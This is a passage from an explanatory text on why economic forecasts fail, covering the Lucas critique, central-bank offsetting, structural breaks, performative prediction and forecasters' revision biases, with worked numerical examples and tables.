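In a 2016 version of the paper, Beaudry and colleagues built the mechanism into a New Keynesian model, the type that most central banks' DSGE models belong to, so economists can model internal cycles without giving up that framework. The estimated model needed only very short-lived shocks to make the cycles irregular, whereas most models need long-lasting shocks to produce realistic recessions. This is attractive because assuming long-lasting shocks is partly a way of adding persistence that the theory does not explain.

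The evidence for internal cycles is stronger if economists count slightly longer fluctuations as part of the business cycle and, in their models, allow people's decisions to reinforce one another through credit. In a 2018 version of their paper, Beaudry and colleagues themselves called the idea "somewhat extreme".

If they are right, recessions should be more predictable than in a linear model, but how much more depends on the shocks to the cycle's timing. Suppose that an undisturbed cycle takes nine years and that output is 2% above trend at its peak. After 18 quarters, output should be at its lowest point. Shocks, however, move the economy forwards or backwards along the cycle. The average forecast for that quarter is

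−2 × e^(−v/2),

where v is the variance of the accumulated timing errors, with a full cycle counted as 2π.

| Model | Forecast 18 quarters after the peak |
|---|---|
| Linear, with 90% of the deviation surviving each quarter | 0.3% above trend |
| Cycle, with timing shocks of typically one quarter | 1.5% below trend |
| Cycle, with timing shocks of typically three quarters | 0.2% below trend |

A forecaster could predict a slump more than four years ahead if the timing shocks are small. If they are large, the forecast again ends close to normal, although the economy is still certain to swing.

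Forecasters have failed to see recessions a year ahead, which is evidence against a regular cycle unless they failed because their models assume a return to the average. Credit booms raise the risk of a crisis without fixing its date, which suggests something between a regular cycle and no cycle. Beaudry and colleagues rely mainly on how well their model reproduces past fluctuations, which does not test whether it can forecast. A stronger test would estimate the model only on earlier data and check whether it gave a higher probability of recession before each one began. But this test would have few cycles to work with, because if a cycle lasts nine years, seventy years of data contain fewer than eight.

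## Theoretical limits on forecasting an economy

There are reasons to think that even a good model would often fail to forecast an economy. Economies don't move in the regular cycles that would let a good enough model predict slumps years ahead. People change their behaviour when policy changes, central banks counteract the inflation they can see coming, the averages that models rely on can shift, and publishing a forecast can affect what happens.

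### The Lucas critique

In the early 1970s, the large statistical models of the economy implied that a government could permanently raise output by accepting higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that these models could not support such a conclusion, however well they fitted the data. People base their decisions partly on what they expect, and their expectations depend on how policy normally works. When policy changes, their expectations change, and so do the relationships that economists estimated under the old policy. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

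In Lucas's version of the Phillips curve, sellers notice at once when the price of their own product rises, but they cannot tell straight away whether other prices are rising as well. If only theirs has risen, it pays to produce more. They therefore produce more than normal when inflation is higher than they expected:

output gap = slope × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose the slope is 0.5 and inflation has been close to 2% for so long that everyone expects 2%. The equation becomes

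output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1.

An economist who fits a line to data from these years will find a stable relation, and may wrongly conclude that inflation of 6% would keep output 2% above normal. Output would stay that high only until people came to expect 6% inflation. The constant would then change from −1 to −3 and the output gap would be 0.5 × 6 − 3 = 0, so the country would have higher inflation and no extra output.

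The slope can change as well. In Lucas's model it is proportional to

variance of relative prices ÷ (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level).

If the two variances are 4 and 1, this ratio is 0.8. If erratic policy raises the second variance to 4, sellers learn that a higher price for their product often just reflects general inflation, and the ratio falls to 0.5. The same inflation surprise then raises output by about three-eighths less.

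Adding past inflation to the equation does not solve the problem. Suppose that 60% of any movement in inflation normally survives into the next year, and people know this. The fitted equation is then

output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 0.3 × last year's inflation − constant.

Adding the two coefficients suggests that permanently raising inflation by one point would permanently raise output by 0.2%. But people would expect the higher inflation under such a policy, so the constant would change and the gain would again disappear.

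The resulting errors can be large. Economists had estimated the effect of a tax credit for investment as if firms believed it was permanent. If firms know that the credit usually lasts a year and then disappears for five, they hurry to invest before it ends. Lucas calculated that the effect could be about 4.5 times as large as the standard method implied, although modelling delays more realistically would probably lower this figure.

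The critique matters less for forecasts under unchanged policy. As long as people keep expecting 2% inflation, the fitted line predicts output as well as the true equation does. Lucas wrote that for short-term forecasting the problem was "of only occasional significance". Forecasters of the time often re-estimated their equations and shifted the constants after a run of errors, which let them keep up with slow changes in behaviour. But a sudden policy change can still make a short-term forecast wrong. If the government announces a temporary income tax, for example, people cut their spending by less than usual because they know their income will recover.

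The Federal Reserve's turn to a much tougher policy in October 1979 was a natural test of how far the relations shift in practice. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little evidence of a direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, but substantial evidence of one on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. Bond investors may have reacted sooner than the people who set wages and prices. This fits Lucas's own view that people learn only gradually about a policy change that nobody has explained to them. An old equation can therefore remain useful for some time after a change of policy, though nobody knows in advance for how long.

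### Policy that cancels what forecasters can see

A central bank that does its job well makes inflation harder to predict. Suppose that everyone can see a pressure on inflation building up, such as fast wage growth, and that the central bank responds to it:

inflation = target + pressure − policy response + noise.

The table assumes that the pressure has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and the noise a standard deviation of 1.

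| Share of the pressure that policy offsets | None | 50% | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of inflation (points) | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of the variation that is predictable | 80% | 50% | 4% | 0% |

If the central bank offsets all the pressure on inflation, a forecaster who understands the economy perfectly does no better than one who always predicts the inflation target. A regression of inflation on the pressure would also show no relation, although the pressure would have raised inflation if the central bank had done nothing. This may partly explain why Phillips curves seemed to stop working after 1984.

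Edge and Gürkaynak use this argument to defend DSGE models, whose inflation forecasts had turned out to contain almost no information. They cite Marvin Goodfriend and Robert King, who showed that inflation is unpredictable in a basic model with slow-moving prices when the central bank responds aggressively. In the simplest such models, keeping inflation at its target also keeps output at potential, so the output gap is unpredictable too. Growth can still be predictable. If output is 1% above potential this quarter and the best forecast for next quarter's gap is zero, growth next quarter should be one percentage point lower than usual.

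The argument does not perfectly fit the Smets-Wouters model, which Edge and Gürkaynak tested. Wages in that model also adjust slowly, so the central bank cannot stabilise prices, wages and output all at once, and the best policy leaves some inflation predictable. Edge and Gürkaynak acknowledge this, but point out that a central bank could still choose to stabilise inflation alone.

Some evidence from US history supports the argument. In *Evolving U.S. monetary policy and the decline of inflation predictability*, Surico and Benati estimated how strongly the Federal Reserve responded to inflation at different times since the Second World War. Inflation was less persistent and harder to predict when the Federal Reserve responded more strongly. A standard model with slow-moving prices produced the same pattern. The historical link is only a correlation, and smaller shocks after the mid-1980s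 could have contributed to it.

But a wrong model would pass the same test. For example, a model in which inflation is a constant plus noise, and policy has no effect on it, also implies that inflation is unpredictable. Edge and Gürkaynak raise this objection themselves and conclude that forecasting results from the Great Moderation cannot show whether a model is right.

Ricardo Reis, in a published comment on their paper, was more critical. Inflation and growth fell sharply from 2008, and the model's errors were large and persistent. Reis argued that this should have been very unlikely if good policy had caused the earlier failures, unless policy suddenly became ineffective. That may have happened, since the Federal Reserve had cut its interest rate almost to zero by the end of 2008 and could hardly cut it further. But the model had no such limit on interest rates, so defending the theory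 this way implies that the model left out something important.

The argument also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Interest rates take time to affect inflation, so a central bank can offset a pressure it sees a year or two ahead, but can do little about one it sees only a few months ahead. Good policy can therefore help explain why forecasts for next year contain so little information, but it is a weaker explanation for poor forecasts of the next quarter.

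It also cannot excuse the forecasting errors of 2021. *Bond Market Views of the Fed* (Bocola, 2025) notes that the Federal Reserve kept its interest rate at zero throughout that year, while inflation rose from April to November. Bond prices suggest that investors came to expect interest rates to respond less to inflation over the next five years. If households and firms thought the same, the Lucas critique would also apply, because models estimated under the earlier, tougher policy would have understated how long inflation would last.

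### Averages that shift

A structural break can ruin forecasts even if policy and people's reactions to it stay the same. Suppose average inflation rises permanently from 2% to 5%. A forecaster still uses an autoregression with a persistence of 0.5 and the old average, so the forecast is 2 + 0.5 × (current inflation − 2). With no other shocks, the one-year-ahead forecasts are as follows.

| Year | Before the shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
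|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (%) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Autoregression (%) | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Same as last year (%) | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both methods miss the shift when it happens. The naive rule recovers after a year, but the autoregression keeps predicting 3.5% a year ahead as long as the forecaster uses the old average. Its longer forecasts are worse, falling to 2.75% two years ahead and approaching 2% further out. Re-estimating the average each year helps only slowly, because after forty years at 2% and four at 5%, the average of all the data is only about 2.3%.

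The naive rule has a cost in normal times. If ordinary shocks with a standard deviation of 1 point hit inflation every year, the RMSEs are:

| | No shift | From the second year after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Same as last year | 1.15 | 1.15 |

The naive rule's errors are 15% larger than the estimated model's when nothing has changed, but 36% smaller after a shift. This helps explain how a rule with no economics in it can beat a carefully estimated model.

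In the 1990s, Michael Clements and David Hendry classified the sources of forecast error and pointed out that unexpected shifts in averages harm forecasts from models that always return to a fixed long-run position. Hendry and Grayham Mizon later extended the argument to the theory behind DSGE models. These models assume that people make the best possible forecasts, given what they know. The mathematics relies on a rule that today's best forecast of next year's forecast is today's forecast. If averages shift without warning, the rule fails, and so do the equations derived from it. For example, people who expect inflation to be 2% in two years' time may, a year later, expect 5% for the same date, though nothing they knew earlier pointed to the change.

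A defender of DSGE models can reply that people know shifts are possible and take them into account. If everyone knows that the average moves from 2% to 5% with a probability of 3% a year, a modeller can build that probability into the equations, and the rule holds again. This works for shifts that have happened often enough for people to know the odds, but it helps little with a pandemic or a new kind of financial crisis.

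The argument bears directly on the Bank of England. In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected responses to the 2024 review of the Bank's forecasting. In one of the harshest, *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, Hendry and Muellbauer (2024) argue that the Bank's previous DSGE model failed badly in the 2008 crisis, and that the Bank then built COMPASS on the same flawed principles. They also complain that the review overlooked such models' tendency to return to an old average, and did not discuss forecasting methods that recover quickly after a shift.

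Hendry and Muellbauer's main example is the OBR, which spent about a decade predicting that UK productivity growth would return to its earlier rate. They report that a version of the OBR's model designed to adapt to shifts would have reduced the RMSE by 75% in the decade after early 2010. But that period suits the method, because productivity growth stayed low. If it had recovered, a method that followed the latest figures would have been slow to predict the recovery. Similarly, a forecaster who applied "same as last year" to British inflation at its 2022 peak would have made a very large error.

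Hendry and Muellbauer also say that the Bank refused to test its model on data from the 1970s because it considered the period irrelevant. They object that a decade with a war, an energy crisis and high inflation was highly relevant to the 2020s. The Lucas critique partly supports the Bank's position, since the Bank had no inflation target in the 1970s and people formed their expectations differently. But the same critique implies that a model estimated on calm years may forecast poorly if people stop trusting the target.

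The economist DeAnne Julius, an early member of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, replies in the same collection that central banks with other types of model presumably missed the surge too. Forecasting methods that adapt quickly make smaller errors after a shift, but they do not predict the shift itself.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

An economic forecast can change what people do, whereas an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse has no effect on the moon. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that this made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his reasoning that a forecast with authority and a wide audience causes economic activity that affects the outcome it was meant to predict.

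Suppose that a forecast of high inflation leads the government to cut spending, so that

inflation = 6 − 0.5 × published forecast.

A forecast can come true even if the government reacts to it. If the forecaster publishes 6%, inflation turns out to be 3%. If the forecaster anticipates this and publishes 3%, the government cuts less and inflation is 4.5%. But if the forecaster publishes 4%, inflation is 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4%, which matches the forecast.

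Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that such a forecast exists under quite general conditions, and Herbert Simon published a similar proof for election forecasts in the same year. In the case of a single variable the proof takes three steps:

1. Assume that inflation always lies between some lowest and highest value, say 0% and 10%, whatever the forecast.
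2. If the forecast is 0%, inflation must be at least as high as the forecast. If the forecast is 10%, inflation must be at least as low.
3. If inflation responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, the gap between the two must therefore be zero somewhere in between.

If a small change in the forecast can make inflation jump, there may be no forecast that comes true. Suppose the government acts only when the forecast is above 5%, and that inflation is 3% if it acts and 6% if it does not. Every forecast up to 5% then leads to inflation of 6%, and every higher forecast leads to 3%, so no forecast can come true.

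A correct forecast may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would need to know exactly how people react to the forecast, including how far they believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of trade under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

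Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can learn suitable forecasts from experience, even if outcomes jump. In the threshold example, the forecaster could publish 5.00% two-thirds of the time and 5.01% the rest of the time. Inflation would then average 5%, so the forecasts would be right on average, although every one of them would miss by about 1 or 2 points. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of whether they are right on average while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Learning is also slow, since halving the remaining error takes about four times as many forecasts. To learn this way, a central bank that publishes four forecasts a year would need many years in which people's reactions stayed the same.

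Some forecasts come true because people believe them. If depositors believe a forecast that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even though it might have survived had they believed a forecast that it was safe. Palacio-Vera finds that where people copy what they expect others to do, a public forecast that people believe can be correct even if nobody could have predicted the outcome privately. Any scorecard would show such a forecast as accurate, even though it succeeded because of the forecaster's influence rather than knowledge of the economy.

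Reactions to published forecasts are unlikely to be the main reason forecasts have done poorly. The Federal Reserve keeps its staff forecasts secret for about five years, so households and firms cannot react to them, but from 1992 on these forecasts were hardly better than public ones. Models that economists run on past data cannot have influenced the outcomes, and they have failed too. The Fed's policymakers do see the staff forecasts and act on them, but that effect falls under the earlier argument that good policy removes predictable inflation.

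### Noise or ignorance

Some of what happens in an economy may be impossible to predict from any information available at the time. Forecasters call this part irreducible noise. In *Random Matrix Theory and the Failure of Macro-economic Forecasts*, Ormerod and Mounfield (2000) argued that this noise makes up most of the variation in economic growth.

They used annual figures for output per person in 17 rich countries from 1871 to 1994. For each country they made a table in which every row contained growth in one year and in each of the 12 years before it. They then calculated the correlations between the 13 columns and summarised them in 13 numbers called eigenvalues, which average 1. If growth follows a strong pattern, such as a regular cycle, a few eigenvalues are much larger than 1. If growth is random, chance alone should keep them roughly within the range

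(1 ± √(columns ÷ rows))²,

which for 13 columns and 112 rows runs from 0.43 to 1.80. To allow for the limited amount of data, Ormerod and Mounfield also simulated 5,000 random tables of the same size. They applied the same method to sunspots, which scientists can forecast well.

| Series | Largest eigenvalue | Largest in random data |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, United Kingdom | 2.18 | 2.01 |
| Annual growth, United States | 2.17 | 2.01 |
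| Annual growth, other 15 countries | 1.96 or less | 2.01 |
| Annual sunspots | 5.39 | 2.01 |
| Quarterly growth since 1947, United States | 3.32 | 2.54 |
| Quarterly growth since 1955, United Kingdom | 2.55 | 2.55 |

Annual growth looked almost random, unlike sunspots. Ormerod and Mounfield concluded that economists could not substantially improve growth forecasts "no matter what economic theory or statistical technique" they used.

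This conclusion goes well beyond the test, which uses only past values of growth and so cannot show whether interest rates, debt or business surveys contain information about future growth. The yield curve, for example, has helped to predict US recessions. The results also show some signs of a pattern. US quarterly growth is clearly outside the random range, and a second test, which examined how each eigenvalue's pattern combines the different years, rejected pure randomness for 8 of the 17 countries.

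In addition, the method detects only straight-line relations. Consider a series in which each value follows from the one before by the rule

next value = 1 − 2 × (current value)².

Starting from 0.3, the series continues 0.82, −0.34, 0.76. Over a long run its values are uncorrelated, so the test would classify it as random, although anyone who knows the rule can calculate the next value exactly. A lack of correlation therefore does not prove that a series is unpredictable. But nobody has shown that growth follows such a rule, and random forests, which can fit many kinds of curve, have improved inflation forecasts only moderately.

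No test can prove that a forecast error was pure noise, because someone may later find information that would have predicted it. A better forecast proves that part of the earlier error was due to ignorance, provided that it uses only data available at the time and its success is not luck. The smallest error that any method has reliably achieved is therefore an upper limit on the noise. For US inflation a year ahead, the best simple methods had an RMSE of about 0.6 percentage points between 1984 and 2004, so the noise in those years was at most about that large and may have been much smaller.

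If forecast errors follow a pattern that the forecaster could have used at the time, that also points to ignorance. The Bank of England made a long run of inflation forecasts that were too low after August 2021, which may be an example.

Economists can also check a model by running Edge and Gürkaynak's proposed test on simulated data under different central bank rules. If the model implied that half of the variation in inflation was predictable under the actual policy, but real forecasts captured none of it, either the forecasters or the model would be wrong. If the model implied that almost none of the variation was predictable, poor forecasts would not be evidence against it, but economists would still need another reason to believe it.

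## How forecasters revise, and what rewards them

Forecasters decide which number to publish and how far to revise it when news arrives. Their employers may reward some of these choices more than others. Forecasters' habits in making these choices could leave forecasts less accurate than the models and data allow, and some of these habits show up in past revisions.

### Revisions that predict the next revision

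Forecasters who take full account of the news leave no pattern in their revisions, so one cut should not make another more likely. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested this with the regression

latest revision = intercept + slope × previous revision.

A positive slope means the earlier revisions were too small. Nordhaus ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of them. He gave a psychological explanation, that "we break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly".

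An and colleagues applied the test to their growth forecasts for 63 countries by checking whether the revision from October to the following April predicted the revision from that April to the next October.

| Slope | Private consensus | IMF |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Emerging economies | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| All countries | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| All countries, years without a recession | 0.35 | 0.13 |
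| All countries, recession years | 0.09 | 0.02 |

When the consensus forecast had fallen 1 point by April, it typically fell another 0.35 points by October. A forecaster who knew this pattern could have made the second cut in April.

An and colleagues conclude that the smoothing disappears in recession years, because neither slope in the last row differs significantly from zero. But their estimate for the consensus is imprecise, and is also consistent with a slope of 0.3. Forecasters did move faster in recession years, cutting their forecasts between April and October by about 1.6 points more than in other years, regardless of their earlier revisions. The larger cuts do not prove that the April forecasts ignored available news, because recession years can be identified only in hindsight.

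### How slowly the average absorbs news

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used a related test to measure how much news forecasters have yet to absorb. They regressed the error of the average forecast on its latest revision, so a positive slope means that the average moved too little. For forecasts of US inflation over the coming year, their slope was 1.2, as Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, report. To interpret this number, suppose the average forecast is a mixture:

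average forecast = (1 − s) × fully informed forecast + s × previous average forecast.

When news arrives, the average forecast moves a share 1 − s of the way to the fully informed forecast and the remaining share s comes later. The slope is therefore s ÷ (1 − s), so a slope of 1.2 means that s is about 0.55.

If forecasters expected 2% inflation and the news justifies 4.2%, their average forecast rises by only 1 point, to 3.0%. Inflation then exceeds that forecast by 1.2 points on average. Without further news, the average forecast would rise to 3.5% a quarter later, then to 3.8% and 4.0% in the following two quarters. In *What can survey forecasts tell us about informational rigidities?* (2012), the same two economists found that forecasters learned even more slowly. After a shock to the economy, average forecast errors took between six months and a year to halve.

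One possible reason is that some forecasters do not update every quarter. Another is that they all update, but cautiously, because each sees only part of the evidence and cannot be sure what it means. Data from Bordalo and colleagues fit the second explanation better. In a typical quarter, only about 5% of the panel in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) left their forecasts for the GDP price index unchanged, whereas infrequent updating could explain the lag only if 55% did. If caution is the reason, the average forecast will lag even if every forecaster makes the best use of limited information.

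Koch and Noureldin ran the same kind of regression on the IMF's inflation forecasts one quarter ahead. The slope was significantly positive for 21 of 54 economies, a sign of too much smoothing. Each country's forecast comes mainly from one IMF economist or a small team, so the explanation cannot simply be that averaging many forecasts hides what individual forecasters know.

Countries whose forecasts showed more smoothing also had larger errors in 2021 and 2022. A slope higher by 0.5 went with an average error about 0.9 points larger. But Koch and Noureldin estimated the slopes on data that include the surge, when the IMF kept raising its forecasts and inflation kept exceeding them. Those quarters push up both the slope and the average error, so some of the link is automatic. Slopes estimated only on earlier data would show whether countries whose forecasts had been revised slowly before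 the surge had larger errors during it.

### Individuals who overreact

Bordalo and colleagues ran the regression on individual forecasters as well as on averages. They used 22 series of forecasts, up to 2016, from the SPF and the Blue Chip survey of financial institutions. The slope for the average forecasts was positive in 17 series, which confirms the slow response, but the slope for individual forecasts was negative in 14. The table shows some of the SPF results.

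| Forecast about a year ahead | Slope for the average | Slope for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, GDP price index | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Inflation, consumer prices | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Real GDP growth | 0.44 | −0.15 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month interest rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Ten-year interest rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |

A negative slope means that individuals revise too much. A forecaster who raises a growth forecast by 1 point ends up, on average, 0.15 points further above the outcome. The exceptions are unemployment and the three-month interest rate, where slopes of 0.34 and 0.27 mean that individuals revised their forecasts too little.

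Individual forecasters can overreact while their average forecast underreacts, because they see different evidence. Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%, but it will turn out to be 4%. Half the forecasters see evidence pointing to 6%, and the other half see evidence pointing to 2%. Judging by past experience, they should move their forecasts halfway towards such evidence, but they all move three-quarters of the way. The first group forecasts 5%, which is too high, and the second stays at 2%. The average forecast rises by 1.5 points to 3.5%, which is still 0.5 points too low. Over many quarters of this kind, the slope would be about −0.33 for individuals and +0.33 for the average.

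Bordalo and colleagues attribute the overreaction to a habit of giving too much weight to outcomes that the latest news has made more likely. They estimate that forecasters respond to news about 50% more strongly than they should. A mistake in recording forecasts could also produce a negative slope, because a figure recorded too high raises the revision and lowers the error. To rule this out, they compared revisions for one quarter with errors for another and still found overreaction.

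### Rewards for standing out and for fitting in

Forecasters may also publish numbers they do not believe. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who all have the same information but earn publicity when they are the most accurate.

Suppose everyone knows that growth will be 1%, 2% or 3%, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, and that forecasters who get it right share a prize. If ten forecasters all say 2%, each can expect 6% of the prize. A forecaster who switches to 1% can expect 20% of it. The incentive to switch disappears when two say 1%, six say 2% and two say 3%, because each can then expect 10%. The distribution of published forecasts then matches the true probabilities, although all ten forecasters hold the same view.

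In the 1997 version of the paper, Laster and colleagues found that the consensus was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters kept departing from it by a wide margin. As the model predicts, the departures were larger in industries where publicity should matter more. The pursuit of publicity could explain why some forecasters are always gloomy, but it does not explain why the consensus misses recessions, because the gloomy and cheerful forecasts in the example cancel out.

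A wish for publicity is unlikely to be the main cause of the apparent overreaction, unless forecasters send the same figures to both the SPF and Blue Chip. Forecasters who want to stand out will lean heavily on private evidence, which could also look like overreaction. That motive should be stronger in Blue Chip, which publishes names, than in the SPF, which keeps panelists anonymous. But the individual slopes for the ten-year interest rate are almost identical, at −0.19 in the SPF and −0.18 in Blue Chip.

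Other rewards encourage herding, which means staying close to what others predict. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Quality of IMF Forecasts* (2014) describes how this can happen inside an institution. IMF reviewers compare each country forecast with those of other forecasters and ask the economist responsible to justify any difference, so staying near the consensus avoids scrutiny. Wrongly predicting a recession may also harm a forecaster more than wrongly predicting a boom.

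Herding is hard to prove from forecasts alone. Bordalo and colleagues cite work by Jeffrey Fuhrer showing that SPF panelists tend to move back towards the consensus after departing from it. But a forecaster who cares only about accuracy should do the same, because the consensus performs so well. An earlier study for the IMF also found that the IMF's forecasts and the private consensus each contained useful information that the other lacked, so neither simply copied the other.

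### Optimism in IMF lending programmes

The IMF has a more direct interest in its forecasts for a country when it lends to that country. Moises Schwartz, then director of its evaluation office, wrote in 2014 that short-term forecasts for lending programmes were unbiased in most cases but tended to be too optimistic in high-profile cases of "exceptional access", where a country borrows more than the IMF's normal limits allow.

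The same problem appears in the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Experience with EA Program Design and Outcomes* (2024), which examined 38 exceptional-access programmes from 2002 to 2023, including those for Greece, Argentina and Ukraine. Forecasts of growth and government budgets were too optimistic in normal programmes, and even more so in these.

An optimistic forecast makes such a loan easier to approve. Lower growth means lower tax revenue, so the country needs a larger loan, deeper spending cuts or relief from its creditors. The IMF's rules for exceptional access also require the country's debts to be affordable, and they look more affordable when the growth forecast is higher. Only five of the 38 programmes included a debt restructuring.

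These countries also faced unusually severe problems, which could have caused larger errors even without pressure on the forecasters. Failure to carry out the agreed policies is a less likely explanation for the extra optimism, because about the same share of programmes went off track in both groups (45% and 47%). The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found no direct evidence that staff had worked backwards from the desired decision, but it did find strong pressures on staff and management in high-stakes cases.

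Not all IMF forecasts are this optimistic. From 1991 to 2011, growth fell short of forecasts made in the spring of the year before by a median of 0.29 percentage points. The median shortfall was 6.27 points in recession years and zero in other years. If forecasters had allowed for the risk of a recession, their forecasts would have been slightly too low in normal years. The median of zero suggests that they usually predicted a normal year, the most likely outcome, and left out the risk of something much worse.

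### What judgment and averaging add

Human judgment also makes some forecasts better. Staff at both the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve beat models at forecasting current-quarter inflation. Much of their advantage came from having more information, but someone had to interpret it, for example by judging how a lockdown would affect output.

The IMF's evaluation office found that more experienced economists made smaller errors in forecasts from 2007 to 2011. Experience of a particular country helped most in low-income countries, where data are scarce and forecasters rely more on judgment. This is indirect evidence that judgment improves forecasts, since nobody compared the economists' forecasts with a model's. Judgment should also improve with feedback, yet only half of the IMF economists surveyed said that anyone had analysed past errors during their time working on a country.

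Averaging helps for a mathematical reason:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts.

If two people forecast 1% and 4% and the outcome is 2%, their squared errors are 1 and 4, or 2.5 on average. Their average forecast of 2.5% has a squared error of only 0.25. The squared error of an average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, and the gap grows as forecasters disagree more. Herding reduces this benefit, while forecasters who stand out in different directions may not harm the consensus.

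Averaging forecasts has a limited benefit because forecasters share most of their errors. A rough calculation from the figures of Bordalo and colleagues suggests that the average SPF forecast has an RMSE about 9% lower for growth and 12% lower for inflation than a typical panelist's. About four-fifths of a typical panelist's squared error is shared by the whole panel, and averaging cannot remove it.

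### How much of the record this could explain

Slow revision is one possible source of these shared errors. The share of the variation in errors that it accounts for is

(slope × standard deviation of revisions ÷ standard deviation of errors)².

The table applies this to the average SPF forecasts about a year ahead, using the results of Bordalo and colleagues.

| Forecast | Share of variation in errors | Possible reduction in typical error |
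|---|---|---|
| Inflation, GDP price index | 30% | 16% |
| Unemployment | 12% | 6% |
| Real GDP growth | 3% | 1% |
| Inflation, consumer prices | 2% | 1% |

These figures overstate how much correcting the forecasts would have helped, because they assume that the person correcting them already knew slopes estimated from the whole period. The results for the two inflation measures may differ so much because the GDP price index data start in 1968 and the consumer price data in 1981. Slow revision causes larger errors when inflation moves in long swings, as it did in the 1970s.

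For recessions, the effect of smoothing depends on the date of the forecast. In October of the year before a recession, the consensus forecast had fallen by about 1 point since April and was still 4.8 points too high. If the slope of 0.35 also applied at that stage, correcting for it would have removed less than 0.4 points of the error. By April of the recession year, the same correction would have removed about 1 point of a 2-point error. Smoothing could therefore explain much of the delay in recognising a recession's depth, but very little of the failure to predict the recession.

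Fear of raising a false alarm does not explain that failure well either. SPF panelists are anonymous, and they can report a higher probability of falling output without predicting a recession outright. Yet the probabilities they gave four quarters ahead were no higher before a fall in output than at other times.

Slow revision may have prolonged the forecast errors during the inflation surge, but it cannot explain the first ones, which came before there were any large revisions to learn from. Even by Koch and Noureldin's estimates, which probably overstate the role of smoothing, inflation in a country whose forecasts were not smoothed would still have been 0.8 percentage points above the forecast made one quarter earlier.
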